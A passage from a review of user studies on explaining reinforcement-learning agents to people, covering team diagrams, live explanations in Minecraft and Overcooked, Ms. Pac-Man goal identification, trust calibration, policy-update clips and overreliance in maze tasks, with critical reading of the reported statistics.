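Task difficulty had a clearer effect than teaching method. On the immediate test, participants predicted significantly fewer of the skateboard robot's routes correctly (p = 0.015). Narayan attributes this to the skateboard task's more finely balanced costs, since fetching the skateboard lowers the cost of later steps but may require a detour. The larger grid may also have contributed.

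The written explanations also partly supported the assumption behind the method. Of the 25 people who wrote them, 15 mostly reasoned about costs and rewards, and they predicted routes better than most of the others. A few mostly copied what they had seen or restated the goal. People who understood the robot may have been better able to describe its rewards, so this does not show that reasoning about rewards caused the better predictions.

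### Drawing the work of a team

Video is less suited to a team of agents, because important events can happen in several places at once. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng summarise a team's work as a Hasse diagram, a chart with arrows from each task to the tasks that must follow it. The order of some tasks is unknown because each robot has its own policy and sees only its surroundings, and the robots have no shared clock.

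Suppose three rescue robots complete four tasks. Robot 1 clears rubble, rescues a victim and then checks the stairs. Robot 2 fights a fire and then rescues the victim with robot 1. Robot 3 helps robot 1 clear the rubble and then check the stairs. The program goes through each robot's tasks in order, adds any new task to the diagram, and draws an arrow from each task to the robot's next one. It then removes every arrow that the others imply, such as robot 3's arrow from the rubble to the stairs, because the diagram already leads from the rubble to the victim and from the victim to the stairs.

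| Task | Robots | Arrows from |
|---|---|---|
| clear rubble | 1 and 3 | start |
| fight fire | 2 | start |
| rescue victim | 1 and 2 | clear rubble, fight fire |
| check stairs | 1 and 3 | rescue victim |

Four tasks can be done one after another in 24 different orders, but this diagram allows only two, because either the rubble or the fire can come first. It also shows that the fire must be out before anyone checks the stairs. This is hard to see in a separate flowchart for each robot, since no robot does both tasks. A reader would have to notice that robots 1 and 2 rescue the same victim, and then combine the two robots' charts.

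The diagrams stay small even for large teams. For nine robots with seven tasks, they had 8 boxes on average, while the separate flowcharts had 534 in total. However, each diagram covers one run and the flowcharts cover 100, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. Each of the 100 runs produced a different diagram, so no single diagram was typical of the team's behaviour.

Boggess and colleagues tested the summaries on 20 people, who used both formats in random order. Participants saw a table of which robots did each task and a list of rules about the order of tasks, both derived from the three most common Hasse diagrams, but not the diagrams themselves. The experiment therefore changed the medium as well as the content.

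With these summaries, people answered an average of 4.25 out of six questions correctly, compared with 3.1 with the flowcharts (p ≤ 0.01, d = 0.96). The questions were about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always had to come before another. Participants could read some of the answers directly from the table or the rules, so the result shows that the format is easier to use, but not that people learned how the team behaves.

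Of seven qualities, including understanding, satisfaction and trustworthiness, participants rated the new format significantly higher only on completeness (p ≤ 0.04), and this difference would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for seven tests. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people liked the flowcharts because they were familiar. Participants already knew how many questions they had got right when they gave their ratings, yet better results did not lead to much better opinions.

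A second experiment, with 21 people, tested written answers to questions such as "What do the robots do after this task?" The new answers distinguished tasks that will happen from tasks that may happen, while the older method listed only those that will happen. People answered far more questions correctly with the new method (d between 2.2 and 3.0) and rated it higher on all seven qualities. However, the test strongly favoured the new method, because some questions asked participants to select every task that could come next, and the older method left out tasks that were only possible.

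## Explanations during live teamwork

People can watch a summary or study a diagram at their own pace, but someone working alongside an agent has to read and act at the same time, so reading an explanation takes attention away from the task. The explanation also goes out of date quickly, since "I'm getting an onion" is useless once the agent has the onion. A skilled player may already predict the agent's actions well enough that an explanation only distracts them.

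### Building a house with a robot

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, studied this problem in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build with blocks. A person and a simulated robot had to complete a house of 89 pieces. Only the person could build, while the robot chopped wood, mined stone, made tools and left spare materials in a shared chest. Participants could always see the robot's view of the game next to their own.

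The researchers wrote two small decision trees by hand for the robot. The robot used one to guess what the person was doing and the other to choose its next job based on that guess. Participants saw no explanation, a short status message such as "Chop Birch Wood", or a decision tree with the current path highlighted.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each kind of display. Every two minutes, the researchers interrupted the game to test the viewers' situational awareness, meaning how well they knew what was happening and what would happen next.

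| Subject of the question | Example | Status message | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| current state of the game | how much wood is in the chest? | no significant gain | no significant gain |
| how the robot decides | does it consider whether it has a pickaxe? | better than no explanation (p < 0.05) | better than no explanation (p < 0.001) |
| what the robot will do | what will it do after its current job? | no significant gain | better than no explanation (p < 0.05) |

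Viewers learned the most from the tree. In the second experiment, 30 people built the house with the robot, once with each display, and the researchers timed them. All had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, and each had first built the house alone. Their solo times fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices.

Novices finished building sooner with status messages than with no explanation or with the tree (p < 0.05 for both). The tree, which had taught viewers the most, gave novices no significant benefit. Experts took longer with explanations than without them (p < 0.05), and they also did worse when the display covered the robot's guess about the person as well as its choice of job.

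Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts already understood the robot reasonably well, so the effort of reading about it outweighed the benefit. This is plausible, but participants' workload ratings did not differ significantly between the displays, so there is no direct evidence of extra effort. The researchers also divided people into experts and novices only after looking at their building times. With groups this small and a p-value of about 0.045 for the experts' slowdown, the result needs to be replicated.

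Participants' ratings did not track their building times. Experts and novices gave similar ratings, and participants found the robot more intelligent and a better teammate when they had the tree than when they had no explanation.

### What a hand-written policy leaves out

A hand-written policy is unusually easy to explain. Paleja and colleagues could limit each tree to three questions, use features with ordinary names, and make sure the display matched the robot's decisions exactly. The robot also finished each job before choosing another, so a status message stayed true while the person acted on it. A learned policy may have none of these properties.

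Experts may also have managed without explanations because the researchers had adjusted the hand-written robot in a pilot study with 30 people until it cooperated well. Learned agents can behave much more strangely. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes one in the cooking game Overcooked-AI that stood still for about 80 per cent of the remaining game after its human partner put an ingredient on the counter to pass it across. Experience with human teammates is little help in predicting such behaviour, so experts might benefit from explanations of a learned agent even though they did not in Minecraft.

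The same paper tested decision trees that agents had learned through reinforcement learning, with 50 people in five groups of ten. One group could study the agent's tree between rounds, without time pressure, but scored no better than a group that played with the same agent and never saw its tree. The trees offered little to learn because they had only two or three end points after simplification. Each end point gave probabilities for several actions, so even someone who understood the tree perfectly could not always predict the agent's next action.

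People who could edit the tree did better than those who could only look at it, but only in one of the two kitchens. The highest scores generally came with a neural-network agent that people could not inspect, probably because it was better at the game. In simulated games, it averaged 403 and 295 points in the two kitchens, compared with 315 and 171 for the trees.

### An agent that chooses again at every step

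Fernandes and Sardinha tested explanations from a learned agent during play. In their version of Overcooked-AI, two cooks carry onions to pots and serve the soup. The path around the central counter is so narrow that the cooks often block each other.

The agent has two levels. A "manager" network chooses one of twelve subtasks, such as "place onion in pot", and a "worker" network chooses the movements to carry it out. The subtasks already have names, so a program can put the manager's choice into words without fitting a separate tree to imitate the agent. The explanation is accurate when it appears, but the manager chooses again at every step of the game, about ten times a second, and has no plan that commits it to its previous choice.

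In a pilot with eight graduate students, the researchers displayed every choice as it was made. The messages changed too fast for people to understand, let alone act on. Many reflected small fluctuations that made no difference to the teamwork, and the students concentrated on the game instead. The researchers then limited the explanations to four kinds of situation:

| Trigger | When it applies | Example of a message |
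|---|---|---|
| blocking | the person is in or next to the agent's path | "Excuse me, I want to serve the soup" |
| critical step | the subtask is essential for progress, such as adding the last onion | "I'll place the onion in the pot" |
| distance | the agent has walked a set distance since its last message | "I'm going to pick up a dish" |
| change of subtask | the manager has switched to something else | "Now I'll pick up an onion" |

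The program waited at least six seconds after each message before giving another. In the text group, each message stayed at the bottom of the screen for four seconds, and the manager made about 40 new choices in that time. The triggers reduced the number of messages, but a message might no longer be true by the time someone acted on it.

### Lower scores and faster improvement

The group without explanations scored higher on average (125 points against 114), but the difference was not significant. The text and speech groups scored about the same (p = 0.745). People with explanations improved faster over the four rounds, but not significantly (p = 0.087).

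Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent. The average scores point to a less favourable possibility. A straight line through four rounds passes through the average halfway between the second and third, so the average and the rate of improvement together give an estimated score for the first and last rounds:

| Group | Average score | Points gained per round | Estimated first round | Estimated last round |
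|---|---|---|---|---|
| no explanation | 125 | 4.6 | 118 | 132 |
| text | 113 | 8.0 | 101 | 125 |
| speech | 116 | 11.2 | 99 | 133 |

On these estimates, the groups with explanations started 17 to 19 points behind. Those who heard speech later caught up fully, while those who read text caught up partly. The messages may have disrupted play until players learned to use or ignore them, or these groups may have started with weaker players by chance. A few initial rounds without explanations would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

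The difference in improvement is also fragile. In a shorter conference version of the paper, Fernandes and Sardinha give the control group's rate as 5.4 points per round and the p-value as 0.158. The published test figures imply that this analysis left out one person.

Text and speech led to almost identical ratings of mental demand (3.1 and 3.2 out of 7), and none of the workload ratings differed significantly. This is weak evidence that the two are equally demanding, because the study could reliably detect only very large differences between them (d of at least 1.12).

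The participants were also experienced players, rating their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average. Their lower scores with explanations are consistent with the Minecraft experts' results, but the study had too few inexperienced players to show whether explanations would help novices.

### The agent that spoke

The clearest difference was in how people felt about the agent. On a questionnaire about their working bond with it, the speech group averaged 3.23 out of 7, the text group 4.26 and the control group 4.65. The speech group rated the bond significantly lower than both the control group (p < 0.001) and the text group (p = 0.017). The text and control groups did not differ significantly.

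Fernandes and Sardinha argue that speech makes the agent seem like a partner that will do what it says. If a human teammate calls out "I'll get the plate", you leave the plate to them, but the agent might say the same and then choose something else a moment later. One participant in the speech group had expected to become more synchronised with the agent over time, but felt that it blocked them more with each round. A silent agent doesn't create this expectation, and one person in the control group wrote that they and the agent "became friends".

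Another possible reading is that announcements that the agent doesn't follow weaken people's bond with it in any medium, provided that people notice them. Several members of the text group noticed the messages only late in the experiment. They had in effect played without explanations, which may be why they rated the agent much as the control group did. One person who did read the text complained that in the last two rounds the agent kept announcing one thing and then doing another.

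If speech itself raises expectations, designers could avoid the problem by using text. If the problem is that the agent doesn't do what it announces, more visible text would cause the same problem, and the better solution is an agent that keeps to a subtask for several seconds. An experiment could test which is right by making the text impossible to miss and comparing the current agent with one that does what it announces.

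The effect may also be smaller than reported. Only ten people heard the speech, and a study that can reliably detect only large effects tends to exaggerate those it finds. Some listeners may simply have disliked the synthetic voice, whose quality depended on their browser. The shorter conference version reports no significant differences in any rating of the agent, so the result seems to depend on how the researchers scored or analysed the questionnaire.

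### Other evidence on speech and text

An experiment with a different cooking game supports the idea that players overlook text. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) paired 68 people with an agent that used a language model rather than reinforcement learning. In some groups, the agent could send messages of up to ten words about its intentions. Most people in those groups said it was hard to pay attention to the messages, and they watched what the agent did instead. Those who managed to read the messages said they avoided repeating work the agent was already doing.

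The groups in which neither side could send messages did best, with average top scores of 177 and 181 with two versions of the agent. The averages were 169 and 170 when only the agent could send messages, and 164 and 165 when both sides could. Messages from the agent seem to have lowered scores even when players mostly ignored them.

Speech does not always damage a partnership. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), 151 people carried a table with a robot in an online task, and some of them tried to turn it in the opposite direction to the robot. When the robot told these participants which way to turn the table, all of them eventually went along, compared with 60 per cent when it said nothing, and trust was about the same. When the robot said "I think I know the best way of doing the task", 79 per cent went along, which was not significantly more than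 with silence. The study did not confirm that trust held up in this case, and some participants did not believe the claim. This robot planned its actions and was not a reinforcement-learning agent, but the result suggests that what an agent says can matter as much as whether it speaks.

The best medium may also depend on the message. *Help or Hindrance* (Tanjim, 2025) tested a robotic supply cart in medical team training. Spoken cues for finding supplies and visual cues for remembering repeated tasks reduced the team's workload compared with a cart that gave no feedback. This makes sense because a person searching a drawer is already using their eyes, while a visual reminder can stay in place until they need it.

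### Arrows for the next three moves

The most encouraging results from Overcooked come from explanations shown as pictures. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a separate network on recordings of an agent's games to predict its next three actions. They displayed these predictions as arrows and icons on the kitchen floor and updated them during play. The network needed no access to the agent's internal workings, so it could be used with agents that have no named subtasks.

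The researchers divided 87 people into groups that saw the predictions, random arrows or no arrows. Each person played with two learned agents in five kitchens. The predictions significantly improved the team's score in four of the five kitchens, while random arrows gave no notable benefit, so merely having arrows on the screen does not explain the improvement.

The exception was a kitchen with an obvious division of labour, where one cook fills the pots and the other serves the soup. Their paths hardly cross, so knowing where the agent will step next helps little. Poor accuracy was not the problem, since the predictions there were right 78 to 83 per cent of the time. In another kitchen, with several reasonable routes, people benefited even though accuracy was only 60 per cent for one of the agents. The value of an explanation seems to depend on whether it can settle a choice the person faces.

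In the four kitchens where the arrows helped, people also felt better able to predict the agent. That evidence is less certain than the p-values suggest, because the published tests appear to treat each person's ratings from the four kitchens as coming from different people.

Continuous arrows worked in Wang and colleagues' game, but continuous messages failed in Fernandes and Sardinha's pilot. This may be because players can take in an arrow without reading, and it appears where they are already looking. The arrows also cover only three moves, or about 0.6 seconds of play, so they don't commit the agent to a plan it could later abandon. However, the two experiments differed in much more than the medium. Wang and colleagues' game ran at half the speed of the other, and their arrows showed movements, while the messages named subtasks. Nobody has tested the same information as arrows and as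 words under the same conditions.

### More time, or an explanation beforehand

Explanations do not necessarily help even without time pressure. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025) tested 279 people in a game where an agent had to work out which station the player was heading for and bring the right tool. The score depended on the number of moves, so players could stop and think. One group could always see which stations the agent still considered possible, another could see this by pressing a button, and a third could not see it.

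The groups did not differ significantly in moves (p = 0.965), time, satisfaction or workload. This study had more than seven times as many participants as Fernandes and Sardinha's, so it is much better evidence that the explanation did little. Players could already see which way the agent was walking and may not have needed the explanation. The agent followed simple rules, so the result might differ for a learned agent with less predictable movements.

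Another option is to explain the agent before the task begins. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), 60 people searched a map for targets with the help of a second aircraft, flown by an agent that followed hand-written rules. Some first read a six-page description of the agent, some flew a practice round with it, and the rest did neither. Both kinds of preparation helped people form sophisticated team strategies sooner, and those who read the description did so fastest.

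The readers also became more cautious, which kept them from reaching high scores. People who had practised took more risks and tried more ways of directing the agent, though they felt they understood its inner workings less well. Most participants found the formulas behind the agent's priorities too complex to use during play. They valued knowing how it chose its targets and that its aircraft could take more damage than their own, so they could send it to dangerous places.

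Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation with practice. For a learned agent, practice is easier to provide than documentation, because nobody has written down the rules the documentation would describe.

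## Trust, confidence and accuracy

People who read a description of their AI teammate before flying with it became more cautious. A change in attitude is an improvement only if the new attitude better matches the agent's performance, so more caution helps when the agent is unreliable. Players felt a weaker bond with the cooking agent that talked, but this may have been a fair response to an agent that did not do what it announced.

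### What calibration means

Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches their own accuracy, or how closely their trust in an agent matches the agent's accuracy. Someone who is 70 per cent sure of each of ten answers is well calibrated if about seven are correct. Trust in an agent is well calibrated when people trust it more in situations it handles well than in those it handles badly.

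*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) measures calibration by comparing people's judgements of a program with its actual performance on the cases they saw. Participants with no medical training estimated the quality of a skin-lesion classifier's predictions in 15 cases. They earned a bonus for accurate estimates, so they had no incentive to report either high or low trust.

Calibration differs from average trust, which is how highly people rate an agent, whether or not it deserves the rating. It also differs from reliance, which is what people do, such as following an agent's advice or letting it play for them. People may rely on an agent they distrust because they have no time to do the task themselves. Satisfaction is also distinct because it concerns the explanation rather than the agent.

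Suppose one Ms. Pac-Man agent completes 90 per cent of its mazes and a faulty one completes 30 per cent. People estimate both figures after seeing one of three explanations or none:

| | Estimate for the good agent | Estimate for the faulty agent | Average trust | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no explanation | 60 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| explanation A | 90 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| explanation B | 90 | 90 | 90 | 30 |
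| explanation C | 30 | 90 | 60 | 60 |

Explanation B raises average trust from 60 to 90, but people now expect the faulty agent to complete three times as many mazes as it does, and they might put it in charge of something important. Explanation A makes people's estimates perfect without changing the average. Explanation C also leaves the average at 60, but people now trust the wrong agent. A single mean rating therefore cannot measure calibration. Researchers need to use agents or situations that differ in quality and report people's trust in each.

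Testing only the good agent would not help either, since explanations A and B both give 90. The trust ratings in *CausalXRL* have this problem. Its eight expert players gave the graphs of single situations average marks above 4 out of 5 for confidence, predictability and reliability. They did not rate a faulty agent, so they might have trusted one just as much.

Explanations do not always raise trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) tested explanations of agents that do not learn. In two of six scenarios, people given full explanations were less likely than people given none to believe that the agent had acted correctly. They also gave lower trust ratings, but that difference could have been due to chance.

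### Naming the goal of a Ms. Pac-Man agent

Towers and colleagues compared people's confidence with their accuracy for four explanation formats. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different reward functions. One earned a point for each pill, and another earned a point for each power pill or blue ghost. A third earned half a point for every time step it survived. The fourth lost half a point for every time step, which trained it to die quickly.

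The 100 participants each answered four questions per format. For each question, they saw a game screen with an explanation of the agent's decision, chose one of the four goals and rated their confidence. Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 25 per cent. Naming a goal is only one measure of understanding.

After the four questions on each format, participants also rated it from 1 to 5:

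| Format | Correct answers | People with 3 or 4 right | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clips of similar situations | 53.0% | 44 | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| forecasts of future reward | 34.9% | 9 | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 8 | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| saliency maps | 22.5% | 5 | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

If all 100 people had guessed, about five would have got three or four answers right. The clips were the only format that led many more people to do so. Accuracy with the sentences and saliency maps did not differ significantly from guessing.

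The formats rank differently by rating. People thought they understood the sentences almost as well as the clips, but they were right only about half as often with the sentences. They may have mistaken understanding a clear sentence, such as "the agent will turn right", for understanding the agent. The forecasts received the lowest ratings on all three questions but had the second-highest accuracy. They were the most technical format, because people had to know what a reward is and how agents learn to collect it.

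### How accuracy depended on the goal

The forecasts did better than guessing mainly because of one goal. People were right 50.5 per cent of the time about the agent trying to die. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. For the other three agents together, people were right about 30 per cent of the time.

With the sentences, people did best on the agent that was trying to survive, identifying its goal 46.5 per cent of the time. This was partly because they chose that answer so often. They picked "survive" for 144 of the 400 sentences, or 36 per cent, so they would have been right about 36 per cent of the time on that agent even if they had learned nothing from the sentences. They chose "eating power pills and ghosts" least often, 59 times.

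The clips were the only format with which people did better than guessing on every goal, but accuracy still ranged from 69.3 per cent for the agent whose goal was power pills and ghosts to 40.5 per cent for the one whose goal was pills. People often confused these two agents. An agent that hunts ghosts also eats the pills in its path, so a few seconds of play may not reveal its goal. Many people also thought the agent whose goal was to die was hunting ghosts, which would look similar in a short clip.

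When people saw saliency maps, their most common answer about the agent's goal was wrong for all four agents. For instance, 37 people thought the goal of the agent that was trying to die was to get pills, while no more than 25 chose each of the other goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people consider important for a given goal differ from those that matter to a neural network. This is plausible, but accuracy was so close to chance that some of the pattern may be luck.

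The comparison can't show why people did best with the clips, because the formats differed in content, medium and time span. Information about the future probably helps people recognise a long-term goal, but the forecasts also covered the future, and people did far worse with those.

### Confident answers that were wrong

The next table shows the percentage of correct answers at each level of confidence, with the number of answers in brackets. It combines "unconfident" with "very unconfident", because people rarely chose the latter.

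| Format | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident | Very confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clips of similar situations | 37.8% (37) | 48.9% (92) | 55.9% (213) | 60.3% (58) |
| forecasts of future reward | 35.2% (88) | 32.6% (132) | 36.9% (149) | 35.5% (31) |
| sentence naming the next action | 33.3% (51) | 28.7% (129) | 29.7% (172) | 20.8% (48) |
| saliency maps | 17.5% (97) | 25.2% (115) | 23.8% (143) | 24.4% (45) |

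People were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, but only 38 per cent of these were right. Their unconfident answers were right 29 per cent of the time. Almost all of this difference comes from the clips, which made people both more confident and more accurate. For the other three formats together, accuracy was 28 per cent when people were unconfident and 29 per cent when they were confident or very confident. If a colleague used one of these three formats to check an agent, their confidence would be almost no help in judging whether they were right.

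The very confident answers about the sentences were right 20.8 per cent of the time, which is below chance. Towers and colleagues conclude that accuracy fell as confidence rose. The evidence for a fall is weak, because only 48 answers were very confident, 10 of them correct, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 34 per cent. But even 34 per cent would be far too low for people who say they are very confident.

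The survey had people rate their confidence in words rather than percentages, so it cannot show exactly how overconfident they were. One person may use "confident" to mean 60 per cent sure and another to mean 90 per cent. Asking people for the probability that each answer was right would have solved this.

People who took longer over the survey were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.325). Towers and colleagues call this relationship weak, and it explains only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. But with 100 participants, it is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.001), so some of the low accuracy may be due to rushing.

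Towers and colleagues acknowledge that they had no attention checks after the opening questions, so they could not identify people who had stopped reading. Several participants said that the task or the explanations confused them. With four questions per format, one mistake changed a person's score by 25 percentage points. The agents sometimes made moves that did not suit their goals, so even someone who read an explanation correctly could have inferred the wrong goal. The study was meant to represent debugging, but the participants were members of the public, and developers might do better, particularly with the forecasts.

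In a Washington State University thesis, *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, Pierson also studied Ms. Pac-Man agents. The study tested 232 people, who saw video summaries, explanations made from data about the agents' play, or both. They predicted the agents' next moves, identified dangers and areas of the maze that mattered to the agents, and judged how capable the agents were. Here too, people's reported trust in an assessment did not directly track performance.

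The data-based explanations led to more correct answers than the videos did, so video is not always the best format for this game. The research also led to a journal article, *Comparing explanations in RL* (Pierson, Arendt and colleagues, 2024).

### Judging whether feedback has improved an agent

People may also have to decide whether to trust a new version of an agent. A correction that helps in one situation can make the agent worse in others, but someone who has just corrected an agent's mistakes will probably expect it to improve. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether side-by-side clips of the old and new policies help people notice when an update has made the agent worse in some situations.

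The agent moved around a grid with coloured balls and lava. It earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for each step. Participants knew these values. In each of five rounds, they watched the agent and corrected its moves. The program then searched a small collection of trained policies for the one that best matched all their corrections so far.

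The researchers told participants that an update could make the agent better or worse. The control group received the new policy automatically, without clips. Everyone else saw clips of both policies and chose which to keep. The clips showed one group the grid where they had given their corrections, another group a random grid, and a third group the grid where the two policies' scores differed most. The analysis covered 280 people.

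People who saw the grid with the largest difference were best at choosing the policy with the higher average score across 18 grids. Their advantage was clearest when the update was harmful. They kept the old policy 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.0 per cent for those who saw the grid they had corrected (p = 0.0002).

When an update improved the agent's play on the familiar grid, people who were shown that grid chose correctly 89.8 per cent of the time, compared with 77.7 per cent for those who were shown the largest difference. The people shown the familiar grid could see that the agent had stopped making the mistake they had corrected, but not what it would do elsewhere.

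The p-values are probably too small. The reported test statistics are too large for a comparison of 62 people with 73, so the main tests must have treated each choice as a separate observation, although choices by the same person tend to be alike. The comparison with the control group is also weak evidence about judgement, because that group had no choice to make. Its updates raised the average score 65 per cent of the time, so anyone who accepted every update would be right about that often while missing every harmful one.

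After the five rounds, participants decided whether they or the agent should play a game for a bonus. Those who had seen the largest differences chose the agent most often, but only their lead over the random-grid group was significant (p = 0.02 in a one-sided test). Choosing the agent more often is a sign of greater reliance, which is good only if the agent plays well enough to justify it.

There is some evidence that people in the group that saw the largest differences considered the agent's quality when deciding whether to let it play. In that group, people who let the agent play had better agents than those who did not (p = 0.006). The other groups showed no such gap, but Solomon and colleagues do not report whether this difference between groups was significant. The right choice also depends on how well each person would have played, and on average people in every group thought they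 played better than the agent.

Satisfaction ratings again did not distinguish the most useful explanation from the others. They averaged 4.98 for the familiar grid, 4.90 for the largest difference and 4.61 for a random grid, and did not differ significantly. People correctly thought the familiar grid was better at showing how their feedback had changed the agent, but this did not help them notice that the agent had become worse elsewhere.

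Showing the grid where two policies' scores differ most can also mislead people. Suppose the old policy scores 6, 5 and 7 on three grids and the new one scores 9, 8 and 3. The new policy is better overall, with 20 points against 18, but the program would show the third grid, where the new policy scores four points lower.

A more basic limitation of the method is that the program can't find the largest difference without scoring both policies by what the user wants. In the experiment, the researchers set the point values, but outside the laboratory, people often give feedback precisely because nobody has written down a good reward function. A program that already had one could reject harmful updates by itself. A designer could instead show situations in which the two policies take different actions, without scoring them, but the study did not test this.

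### Why people accept wrong advice

Overreliance means accepting a program's wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Earlier studies mostly found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. One possible reason is that people trust a program more simply because it gives explanations. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose another reason, that checking an explanation is often as much work as doing the task.

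Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a correct answer. Suppose someone can solve a small maze in ten seconds, or use an explanation to check a program's suggested route in eight. The explanation saves only two seconds. If a large maze takes two minutes to solve and the route still takes only 15 seconds to check, the explanation makes checking worthwhile. The researchers therefore predicted that explanations would reduce overreliance more in harder tasks, as long as the explanations were easy to check.

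In five experiments with 731 people in total, researchers asked participants to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI adviser. They set the adviser's accuracy at 80 per cent in most of the experiments, close to what people achieved alone in pilot studies. When the adviser was wrong, its suggested route passed through a wall, so people could always discover the mistake by following the route.

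| Maze | Effect of highlighting the suggested route |
|---|---|
| 10 by 10 squares | no clear change in overreliance |
| 25 by 25 squares | no clear change in overreliance |
| 50 by 50 squares | less overreliance |

Without explanations, people accepted more of the adviser's wrong suggestions in the medium mazes than in the easy ones, so difficulty increased overreliance. But it also gave people a reason to use an explanation. In the hardest mazes, people who saw the route also chose the right exit more often, so they were not simply rejecting more suggestions regardless of whether they were right.

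The format of an explanation had a large effect on how many wrong answers people accepted, even when the content was the same. Participants who read the route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right, up", had to trace it themselves. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the route highlighted, and about as many as people with no explanation. When the highlighted route turned blue after passing through a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer. That result comes from only 15 people, but it suggests that people can avoid overreliance when mistakes are obvious.

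People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last experiment, the researchers measured how much people valued explanations by repeatedly offering them a choice between mazes without an explanation at full pay and mazes with one at lower pay. The lower pay fell when people chose the explanation and rose when they declined it. People gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

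The account did not hold for every task. Vasconcelos and colleagues first ran two experiments with questions about Wikipedia articles, but stopped them early because the effects did not appear to be large. They suspect that even the longer texts were easy to skim. This explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the results, which shows how hard it can be to know in advance whether a task is difficult enough.

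Explanations can reduce overreliance without being easier to check. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, de Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) gave only part of an explanation to people who were looking for the shortest path through a network or correcting short texts. This reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, although the results varied with task difficulty and with how much people enjoy thinking. The finding can still fit the cost-benefit account, because people who have to complete an explanation themselves cannot accept it without effort.

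### From mazes to learned policies

The maze adviser was not a reinforcement-learning agent, and its explanations let people verify its advice, which most explanations of learned policies do not. A route that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. Reward bars show only the agent's own estimates, so if a bar gives −7 for dying, people cannot tell from the screen whether −7 is correct. Saliency maps give them even less to check, because a map does not include an estimate of how good the action is.

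Explanations of agents may also become harder to check as tasks get more difficult. Highlighted routes stayed easy to follow as the mazes grew, but a complete decision tree or a full set of reward bars usually grows with the task. If checking an explanation gets harder as fast as doing the task does, the cost-benefit account does not predict less overreliance. Someone playing alongside an agent also has little time to check anything. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos noted that developers have few techniques that make checking much easier than doing the task.

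The maze experiments also show why researchers should measure trust and reliance separately. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust constant by not telling people how accurate the adviser was and by giving no feedback during the main task. They still changed how much people relied on the adviser by varying the size of the maze, the form of the explanation and the payment. A person may follow an agent's advice in a difficult task because checking it is too much work, even if they don't trust it much.

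A short video of the agent's plan is probably the closest equivalent to a highlighted route. If it shows Ms. Pac-Man running into a ghost, a viewer can reject the plan without understanding the network. But the program has to predict how the ghosts will move, so a mistaken prediction could make a bad plan look safe.
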